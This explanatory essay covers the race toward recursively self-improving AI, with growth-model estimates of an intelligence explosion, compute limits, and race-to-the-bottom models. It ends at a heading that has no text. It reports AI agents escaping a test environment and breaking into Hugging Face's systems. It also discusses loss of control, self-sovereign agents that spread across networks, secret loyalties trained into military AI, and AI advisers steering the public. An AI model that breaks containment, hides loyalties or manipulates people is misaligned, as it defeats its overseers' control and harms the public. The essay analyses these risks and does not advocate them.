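# The race to build self-improving AI, and whether wide distribution prevents concentrated power

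## The two claims and the terms they use

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI, and some of them openly plan to automate AI research. The US government wants American companies to win. Two claims recur in the argument over this competition. The first is that the race pushes developers into self-improvement before anybody knows how to do it safely. The second is that spreading the technology widely keeps any single company, government or AI system from gaining overwhelming power.

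### The race claim and the distribution claim

The race claim gained wide public attention on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its chief rival, OpenAI, working on the first stage of model training. He posted that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at all intellectual work. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

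Coxon also tried to explain why people who fear a technology go on building it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not really taken in the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but they believed that no rival would be as careful as they were, so they had better get there first. This version of the claim requires only that each developer trust itself more than the others, not that any of them be reckless. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave a similar account in a personal capacity, saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within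 a decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

All of this is testimony about motives, and Coxon himself acknowledged its limits. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he told an interviewer that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that people under competitive pressure would later start to skip steps in oversight.

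A race is a competition in which each developer's reward depends on reaching the goal before the others. Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can catch up. A developer can pledge to pace itself, or all developers can accept a common rule that limits them all at once. Coxon hoped for pacing agreements among the US companies, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

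OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist state the distribution claim plainly in *Built for broad benefit*: "We believe the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They oppose concentration of power, where one person, small group, company, government or AI system can override everyone else.

"Distribution" is a slippery word here, because the thing that spreads can be any of the following:

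- access, meaning the right to use a model that somebody else runs
- weights, the trained parameters that make up the model itself
- compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that training and running AI require
- income from AI
- decision rights, a say in what developers build and how people use it

A person can have one of these without the others. Someone with an account at an AI company has access, but the company can close the account at any time. Altman and Pachocki promise everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", which is access. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) They also want everyone to share in the prosperity, which is income, and they want many countries and communities to "hold power", which sounds like decision rights. Their plan doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the weights of its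 best models.

In the same short document in which it favours wide distribution, OpenAI also plans to build an automated AI researcher. It expects AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of its research, alongside its staff, by March 2028. It also calls for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed.

### Self-improvement, from Good to the present

The idea is half a century older than the companies. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), whose abstract opens with the statement that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good meant a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better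 ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that popular retellings sometimes drop.

The argument shows that improvement could continue without people, but not that each round will be as large as the one before. The improvements could shrink until they stop. Good knew that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Three years earlier, he had called it "odds on" that there was none and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

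Later writers called the idea the technological singularity, and it stayed theoretical for decades. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how quickly that changed. As a small test, Conitzer, a game theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, used an ordinary account to ask an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, with no further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. The resulting model was poor, as one would expect with so little compute. The test shows that AI can carry out many of the steps in building a model, but it leaves open whether AI can find the ideas needed for a better successor.

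People use "self-improvement" for very different amounts of automation, which causes much confusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It is more useful to treat self-improvement as a matter of degree, according to how much human work remains. The research group Epoch AI has a scale for this that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Its upper levels match the three degrees that matter most.

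| Degree | What people still do | Epoch AI's level |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up human researchers | Choose the problems and closely direct each large piece of work | AL3, "collaborates" |
| AI does most of the work under human direction | Give a high-level instruction and supervise | AL4, "leads" |
| AI runs the whole cycle | Nothing that the process has to wait for | AL5, fully autonomous |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at AL5 would find a problem, decide what work it requires, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and ran none of it with full autonomy.

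It would be a mistake to wait for AL5 before worrying. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, objected to an Anthropic risk report on the grounds that research could speed up a great deal before AI automates all of it, and that this speed-up could also contribute to the danger. The border between the last two degrees is also less sharp than a table suggests. People might have to approve every step when the steps have become too hard for them to follow and the AI system tells them that each one is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers will find it hard to overrule a superhuman one about its own successor. The AI system would then be running the cycle in practice, even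 though the researchers formally direct the work.

### Who is competing, and for what

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, and the best-known Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Their models score close together on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare models' answers and vote. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores for March 2026 of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google, 1,481 for OpenAI, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. By the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's best model would win about 53 percent of votes against OpenAI's and about 61 percent against DeepSeek's. Voters' preferences in chat are a weak guide to which model would be better at AI research.

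Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. These developers overlap heavily with the Chinese ones. In an early September 2026 ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which The Code reposted, the five strongest open-weight models all came from Chinese companies. The top two scored 44, compared with 53 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Some start-ups also pursue self-improvement as their whole business. Conitzer names Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence (a different company), Mirendil and Discovery Loop.

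The race offers several prizes, so a remedy that removes one incentive may leave the others in place. One prize is money. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI reportedly at more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan's account in September. Another is the lead itself, meaning how far one developer is ahead, which people measure either in months or as a ratio of capability. Governments care about the national lead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying "We can't pause," because China won't, and if China pulled ahead then nothing else would matter. Coxon described a further prize at Anthropic, being the careful developer that gets there first, and offering more money would not remove that incentive.

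### Three ideas from economics

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, such that nobody would do better by changing only their own. It need not be a good outcome. Conitzer gives the example of a house with two apartments, built so cheaply that it may be extremely flammable. If the materials are bad, one candle in either apartment will burn down the whole house. Both tenants like candles, but neither would light them if they lived there alone. If one tenant lights candles anyway, the other can't make the house any safer by giving them up, and may as well enjoy them too. Both tenants lighting candles is therefore an equilibrium, but neither lighting any is also an equilibrium and is far better for both.

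A prisoner's dilemma has no such second equilibrium. Suppose two cafés on a square each earn 100 a night when both close at eight. If only one stays open until midnight, it earns 130 and the other falls to 60. If both stay open, they share the same customers, pay more wages and earn 80 each. Each café earns more by staying open, whatever the other does (130 rather than 100, or 80 rather than 60), so both stay open and end up worse off than if both had closed at eight. Economists use the term "dominant strategy" for a choice that is best whatever the others do.

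An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on other people. A driver who speeds down a residential street gets home three minutes sooner, but the children on the pavement bear most of the added danger. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on everyone else.

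Conitzer combines the last two ideas in a small game. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it, and each start causes expected damage of 0.75 to both. A developer that starts alone gains 0.25, while its rival loses 0.75. Each loses 0.5 if both start and gets zero if neither does. This is the cafés' situation again, with starting as the dominant strategy. Whether the real competition looks like this or more like the flammable house depends on how large the damage is and whether two attempts are more dangerous than one, which people who agree that self-improvement is dangerous still dispute.

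### Three feared outcomes

"AI takeover" can stand for several disasters, and people who use the phrase often have different ones in mind.

One risk is an accident or loss of control, in which an AI system does something that nobody wanted and, in the worst case, people cannot stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction, separately from malicious use. In a contained example from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Accidents can range from incidents like this to human extinction, and they need not leave any person or machine in charge.

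Rule by a few people is nearly the opposite problem, since it requires AI that obeys its owners. Anthropic imagines organisations of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and mentions the surveillance of whole populations as one possible use. Until now, a government that wanted to watch everyone has needed many willing officials. With such AI it would need very few, so there would be fewer people who could refuse to take part.

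In the remaining case, AI systems hold the power. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, forming something like corporations or even societies. Anthropic raises the possibility that a self-improving model comes to dominate the economy. AI systems could gain this power because people lose control of them, or because people willingly hand over one decision after another to systems that decide better.

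A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse, as the oldest proposal does. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one ultraintelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He added cheerfully that American and Russian machines might decide by themselves to join up, "a possible route to world government". People who fear rule by a few, or rule by AI systems, would want to prevent such outcomes.

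Success at alignment has a similar downside if it means only that AI does what its owner wants. It makes loss of control less likely but gives the owner a perfectly obedient workforce. Publishing the weights weakens that owner, because nobody can then cut off the public's access. It also makes the model impossible to withdraw, and an agent of the sort Ball describes would benefit from a copy that no company can switch off. How bad this is depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology favours attackers or defenders.

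Slowing down could also concentrate power. Anthropic warns that if one careful developer slows down, the least cautious may catch up. A common rule would avoid this, but developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped too, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Somebody would have to inspect the data centres and rule on violations, and whoever did that would hold a good deal of power.

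The two claims need to be judged together because wider distribution affects both. Suppose distribution works as its supporters hope, and twenty parties can build frontier systems where five could before. The leader then faces more rivals able to check it, but all twenty parties can endanger everyone by moving too fast, and a common rule has to bind all of them.

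## How self-improvement could turn a small lead into lasting power

The fear that the race could have a single, permanent winner rests on three assumptions: AI systems that do AI research will keep accelerating it, the acceleration will favour whoever is already ahead, and the winner will be able to turn better software into control over other people. Any of these could be false even if the others are true. For example, AI might greatly accelerate research but be available to everybody, or one company might get far ahead but still depend on customers, courts and the electricity grid.

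### The feedback loop

Most formal work on the first step adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 with the whole economy in mind. For AI, let A stand for the level of the software, meaning how much useful AI a developer gets out of a given amount of hardware, and C for compute. Once AI systems do the research, A times C measures the research workforce, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. The software then improves at the rate

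dA/dt = d · A^(1−b) · (A·C)^k

where d is a constant that sets the units. The exponent k is the return to research effort. If k is 1, twice the workforce makes twice the progress, and if k is lower, the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, a team that never grows makes only half the percentage gain each time the software level doubles, because the easy ideas are gone.

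Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software, d · C^k · A^(k−b). With fixed compute, only the last factor can change. If k is larger than b, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, it stays constant. If k is smaller, it falls toward zero, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

Suppose b = 1 and k = 1.2. Each doubling of the software level multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next one takes 0.87 times as long. If the first takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take 35 months, compared with 60 at a steady pace. By then, progress is four times as fast as at the start. With k = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the same improvement takes ten years. Taken literally, the case with k = 1.2 also fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. Physical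 limits must stop the acceleration at some unknown point.

The condition determines only whether a speed-up sustains itself, so automation could still bring a large one-off speed-up even if the condition fails. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of words that models read and write. In one test, models produced about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's, and that OpenAI uses none of its computing power to serve customers.

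If k exceeds b, the ratio k/b, usually written r, is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from historical data by comparing growth in the number of papers in a field, a proxy for research effort, with the pace at which the field's software improved. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain. The widest of the three 90 percent intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only one of the three lies wholly above 1.

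Chan and 21 co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, averaged these estimates to get k = 1.40 and b = 1.01, and assumed a first doubling of 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. They say that if r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and a year's worth at the present pace would take five weeks.

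A k of 1.4 looks suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, even though one would expect some of them to get in each other's way. The most likely explanation is that compute grew alongside the workforce during the years the data cover. An estimate that ignores this credits researchers with progress that came from more compute, and Chan and colleagues accept that this would push r up. Other errors push r down. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models borrow ideas from neighbouring fields and from universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly than in the companies. Counting that effort would lower the growth in inputs behind the same progress, and so raise r.

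Another problem is that A combines two kinds of improvement, running the same AI on less compute and making a more capable AI. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would still be no help in designing its successor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a separate return for each kind of improvement and finds that, with other inputs fixed, an explosion happens only if the smaller return exceeds 1. So a developer cannot make up for stagnating capability by running more copies. The published estimates of r don't separate the two returns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which reviews an earlier study of the same kind, calls the evidence inconclusive but an explosion plausible enough to prepare for, and that still seems about right.

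### Whether compute stops the loop

AI researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows rapidly while the number of chips stays the same, most of them may have little to do except wait for chips.

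How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work through three cases:

- If thought readily replaces experiments, the old condition stands and k only has to exceed b.
- In an intermediate case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, extra researchers always help but help less and less. Only labour's share of k counts, so that a share of one-third means k must be more than three times b.
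- If thought is a poor replacement, research effort has a ceiling that no number of AI researchers can break through. An explosion then requires b to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the software improves. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Ho and Whitfill applied the intermediate case to their own estimates of r. They guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending at the leading companies, so they cut each estimate to a third of its original value, which puts all of them below 1.

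Compute may limit how much extra labour can speed up progress, but that limit could be high. Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a number, ρ, which is negative for poor replacements. If compute and labour have equal weight, unlimited labour can multiply the pace of progress by at most 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 if ρ is −0.2 and only 4 if it is −0.5. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a figure of about 30 for ρ = −0.2, meaning that even an endless supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Such a limit would end the runaway process, but only once a year of progress at today's pace took about twelve days. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces compute, using changes in their relative prices, and got inconclusive results.

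Much depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models. If an idea has to be tried at nearly full scale, experiments need more computing power as models grow. More efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and models in the same proportion. If researchers can instead extrapolate from small runs, as they already do for some purposes, AI researchers might get much more out of the same chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that settling this would take data that only the companies have.

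A self-improvement loop can also run fast for a while and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, and the gains would end there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. They also think that AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at the messier work on which most of the economy depends. Large training runs can take three months or more, which limits how short each round of improvement can be unless developers improve existing models instead of starting afresh.

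Fixed compute is an artificial assumption, because the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. But the assumption also removes a large part of what has driven AI progress so far. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from using more compute. If that is right and the stock of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to maintain the present pace of progress.

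### Where the loop stands in 2026

AI's share of AI development work has grown very quickly. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report from the company's figures that the share of research and development led by Claude rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI cost about $50 a day in April 2026 and roughly $600 in late August, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted. He guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

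All of this measures how much work AI does or how much money goes into it, but the loop depends on how much a better model speeds up the making of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this speedup. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. They calculate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Opus 4.8.

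They then compared this threshold with actual gains. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

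Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and the top of that range would come to only about 4 percent a point. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency has been tripling each year, but the highest estimate they list is a tenfold improvement each year. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they found. So the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends on which estimate of past progress is used. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they rely on this calculation. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration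 "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Closer studies of the research itself are more sobering. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent speed-up, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and an already highly optimised version of the program, but the models contributed only small improvements.

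*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but pick only the low-hanging fruit. The robots are useful in a fresh orchard but soon run out of work where most of the low fruit has already been picked. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. AI is getting better at research judgement, though. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with its staff's, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models.

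### How a lead grows, and how it leaks away

A lead that stays the same length in months can become a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every six months, a developer three months ahead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the developer's systems are 8 times as capable. The ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time.

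| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 16 times |

The worked case with b = 1 and k = 1.2 is milder. A follower three months behind on the same course starts at a disadvantage of about 1.4 to 1. This grows to 3.2 to 1 after the leader's ten doublings, even though neither side has changed what it does. If the follower also has less compute, the gap in months widens too. With half the leader's compute and the same software, the follower would progress at 44 percent of the leader's speed.

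The model behind these ratios cannot distinguish between two kinds of advantage that matter very differently for power. A factor of 8 could mean eight times as many researchers of the same quality, which a rival might match by spending more. It could also mean systems that find weaknesses the rival's own systems cannot detect, a problem the rival could not fix by spending more on its weaker systems.

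The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the lead stays constant in months. Companies learn from each other's products and publications. Staff change employers and take what they know with them, as Coxon did when he went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Thieves can copy a model's weights, which would give them the finished product without the research, and some developers publish their weights. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months while using less training compute. A May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson, which Chan and colleagues cite, put the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones at four months.

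Four months is a short time for a company to turn a lead into anything permanent. But if capability ever doubled monthly, a four-month lead would mean a 16-fold advantage, as the table shows. The four-month gap dates from a period of ordinary progress, so it is little evidence of what would happen if the leader's research suddenly sped up and its rivals' did not.

Whitfill has questioned whether self-improvement favours the leader. Suppose a company's first model builds a second, and the second builds a third. A rival that obtains the third model can use it to build a fourth and take the lead without going through the earlier rounds. In a slower race the follower has to redo most of the work, but here the model it copies can do the research needed to build the next one.

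The leader could keep its best model for its own research and offer customers a weaker or more specialised one, or it could limit how much outsiders use its best model. Companies already use some models internally that they have not released. But a company that withholds its best model gives up revenue that it could have spent on compute. The model could also still be stolen. A thief with less compute could run fewer copies, so stolen weights are worth most to rivals that already have a lot of compute.

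I would therefore expect the answer to depend heavily on a decision that the leader makes, about whether to sell what it has built.

Whether a small lead became lasting power would also depend on how long outsiders remained unaware of the stronger model. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use their systems internally first, so a large part of AI research could be automated before anyone outside knew.

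### From better AI to control over people

Chan and colleagues write that existing checks on power, whether between states or between branches of one government, work only while no party can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A party with that advantage might use it in several ways. Hadshar (2025) describes them most fully in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and calls many of them speculative.

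The most direct way to turn a small lead into lasting power is to seize a state. A coup, like the surveillance of a whole population, has always needed the help of people who could refuse. Chan and colleagues, citing work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar on AI-assisted coups, point out that automating a state's main functions reduces the human support needed to take it over.

Hadshar describes three ways of getting control of enough military AI. A head of state could have the systems trained to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone with access to the training process could give them a secret loyalty, so that they behave as intended until it is time to act on it. Later systems might inherit that loyalty if the earlier ones help to build them. A company or country with a strong advantage in hacking could also break into many systems at once, and either disable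 them or use them against their owners. A coup might not need many systems, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

There are several objections to this scenario. Coups almost never succeed in mature democracies, and armies have good reason to test autonomous weapons before relying on them. Hadshar answers that a conflict between great powers could make armies rush, and that even rigorous testing might miss a secret loyalty. A plotter also has to trust the AI, which could turn on them if it doesn't reliably do what its owners want. Whoever takes over one country would still face all the others. A large military lead might be enough to overcome them, but the prospect of such a lead could also provoke them to strike first.

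A slower way to gain power is to outgrow everyone else. A party that keeps a monopoly on the best AI, and whose economy grows faster than the rest of the world's, eventually owns nearly everything, but this could take decades. If a country with a quarter of world output, about the largest share any has today, grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would have half of world output after about five years and 99 percent after 24. If its output doubled every year, it would reach those shares in under two years and under nine years. A company that started with 1 percent, which is more than any company earns now, would need twenty years at 30 percent growth to equal the rest of the world.

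The monopoly has to last throughout that time, in an industry where open models have been running four months behind. Other countries would also get richer by trading with the leader, and could refuse to sell it land, minerals or chips. Hadshar acknowledges many such complications and thinks that outgrowing the world would take a concerted effort. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a version in which governments help by exempting AI companies from ordinary rules, because they are desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals. The companies take over energy, logistics and other industries and become partners of the security services, until they can punish a whole country by denying it access to AI. Carvalho adds that this depends on how easily competitors can catch up.

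Carvalho's second mechanism has no such condition. Ordinary people have power partly because others need their work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Workers can strike, and they pay taxes, so governments gain from keeping them healthy and educated. If AI and robots did the work, and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose its selfish reasons to look after its citizens. Carvalho expects that elites would then want to undo reforms such as public education, and would have no incentive to support a universal basic income. People could still vote, but events may move too fast for elections every few years to influence them.

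One party might overpower its rivals if a feedback loop gave it a lead and then a monopoly. But people could lose their bargaining power whether there is one AI company or fifty, because that requires only that machines become cheaper than people at most work. A close race between many companies could even make this happen sooner.

It has hardly begun, however. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. In the survey that Hadshar uses, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, although many people expect it much sooner. That forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and employers, voters and regulators may be slow to allow it.

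Power gained in any of these ways might be unusually hard to take back. Strikes and uprisings achieve little against a ruler who needs neither workers nor soldiers. A dictator's successors often change course, but AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died. If only one power were left in the world, no foreign rival could bring it down either.

Hadshar's main reason for hope is that nearly everyone stands to lose from such an outcome, including most people who are powerful today, but they would have to notice in time. She imagines a fictional company, Apex AI, whose systems draft a government's proposals and also advise the public. When the president tries to block the company's merger with a competitor, economic models from the council that oversees AI predict a collapse, and citizens who ask their AI advisers are told that the merger serves the national interest.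 The proposal to block the merger soon fails, without anyone having to seize power.

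## Why competitors choose speed over safety

Developers who notice the danger in time may still not slow down. Conitzer's game showed why in the simplest case, where two developers decide only whether to start self-improvement. In richer models, they also decide how fast to go and how much safety to give up. The pressure to trade safety for speed has a different cause in each of three such models, and a fourth contradicts them on whether a crowded race is worse than a race between two. This disagreement matters for the claim that wide distribution prevents concentrated power, because spreading the ability to build frontier systems adds competitors.

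### Skill, risk-taking and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

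A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the others. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity here measures only how much a team loses when a rival succeeds first, so a friendly company that would miss out on a fortune has high enmity.

The maximum μ represents how much capability matters. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the team that takes the most risk wins.

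Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth about AI research in 2013, since nobody knew how hard the problem was.) All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning goes up by 1/μ times that amount. Winning rather than losing is worth s·e, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. Against this, the team makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time. It stops cutting safety when gain and loss are equal:

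s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e·n)

If μ/(e·n) is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n). With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, that is 50 percent for two teams (n = 2) and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five. Extra teams raise the risk because a team's precautions only matter if it wins, so a team that is less likely to win sacrifices less by being careless.

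Surprisingly, teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities or their own. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks to compensate. If every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. Suppose the leader's capability is higher by Δ and its safety level is s. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its own safety Δ lower, so its AI works with probability s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. When the two strongest teams are nearly level, Δ is tiny and the winner takes almost no precautions.

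The formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When enmity (e) and the importance of skill (μ) are both low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

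The leading developers publish test scores, and their AI systems rank close together. In this model of the race, that is about the worst position to be in, although published scores are weak evidence about systems that a company keeps private.

The model's biggest weakness is that each team chooses its safety level once and can't change it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that such a static race leaves out how teams observe rivals and coordinate over time. The result about information therefore concerns only knowing how strong a rival is before making that one choice. It gives no reason to think that developers would be safer if they couldn't check whether a rival had kept a promise to slow down.

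Two of the model's other assumptions are hard to accept for AI. In the model, a team that loses the race harms nobody, however careless it is, but a real developer that finishes three months late can still cause a disaster with its own system. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also treats disaster as equally bad for every team. A developer that expected to survive its own accidents would take more risks.

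### Splitting resources between speed and safety

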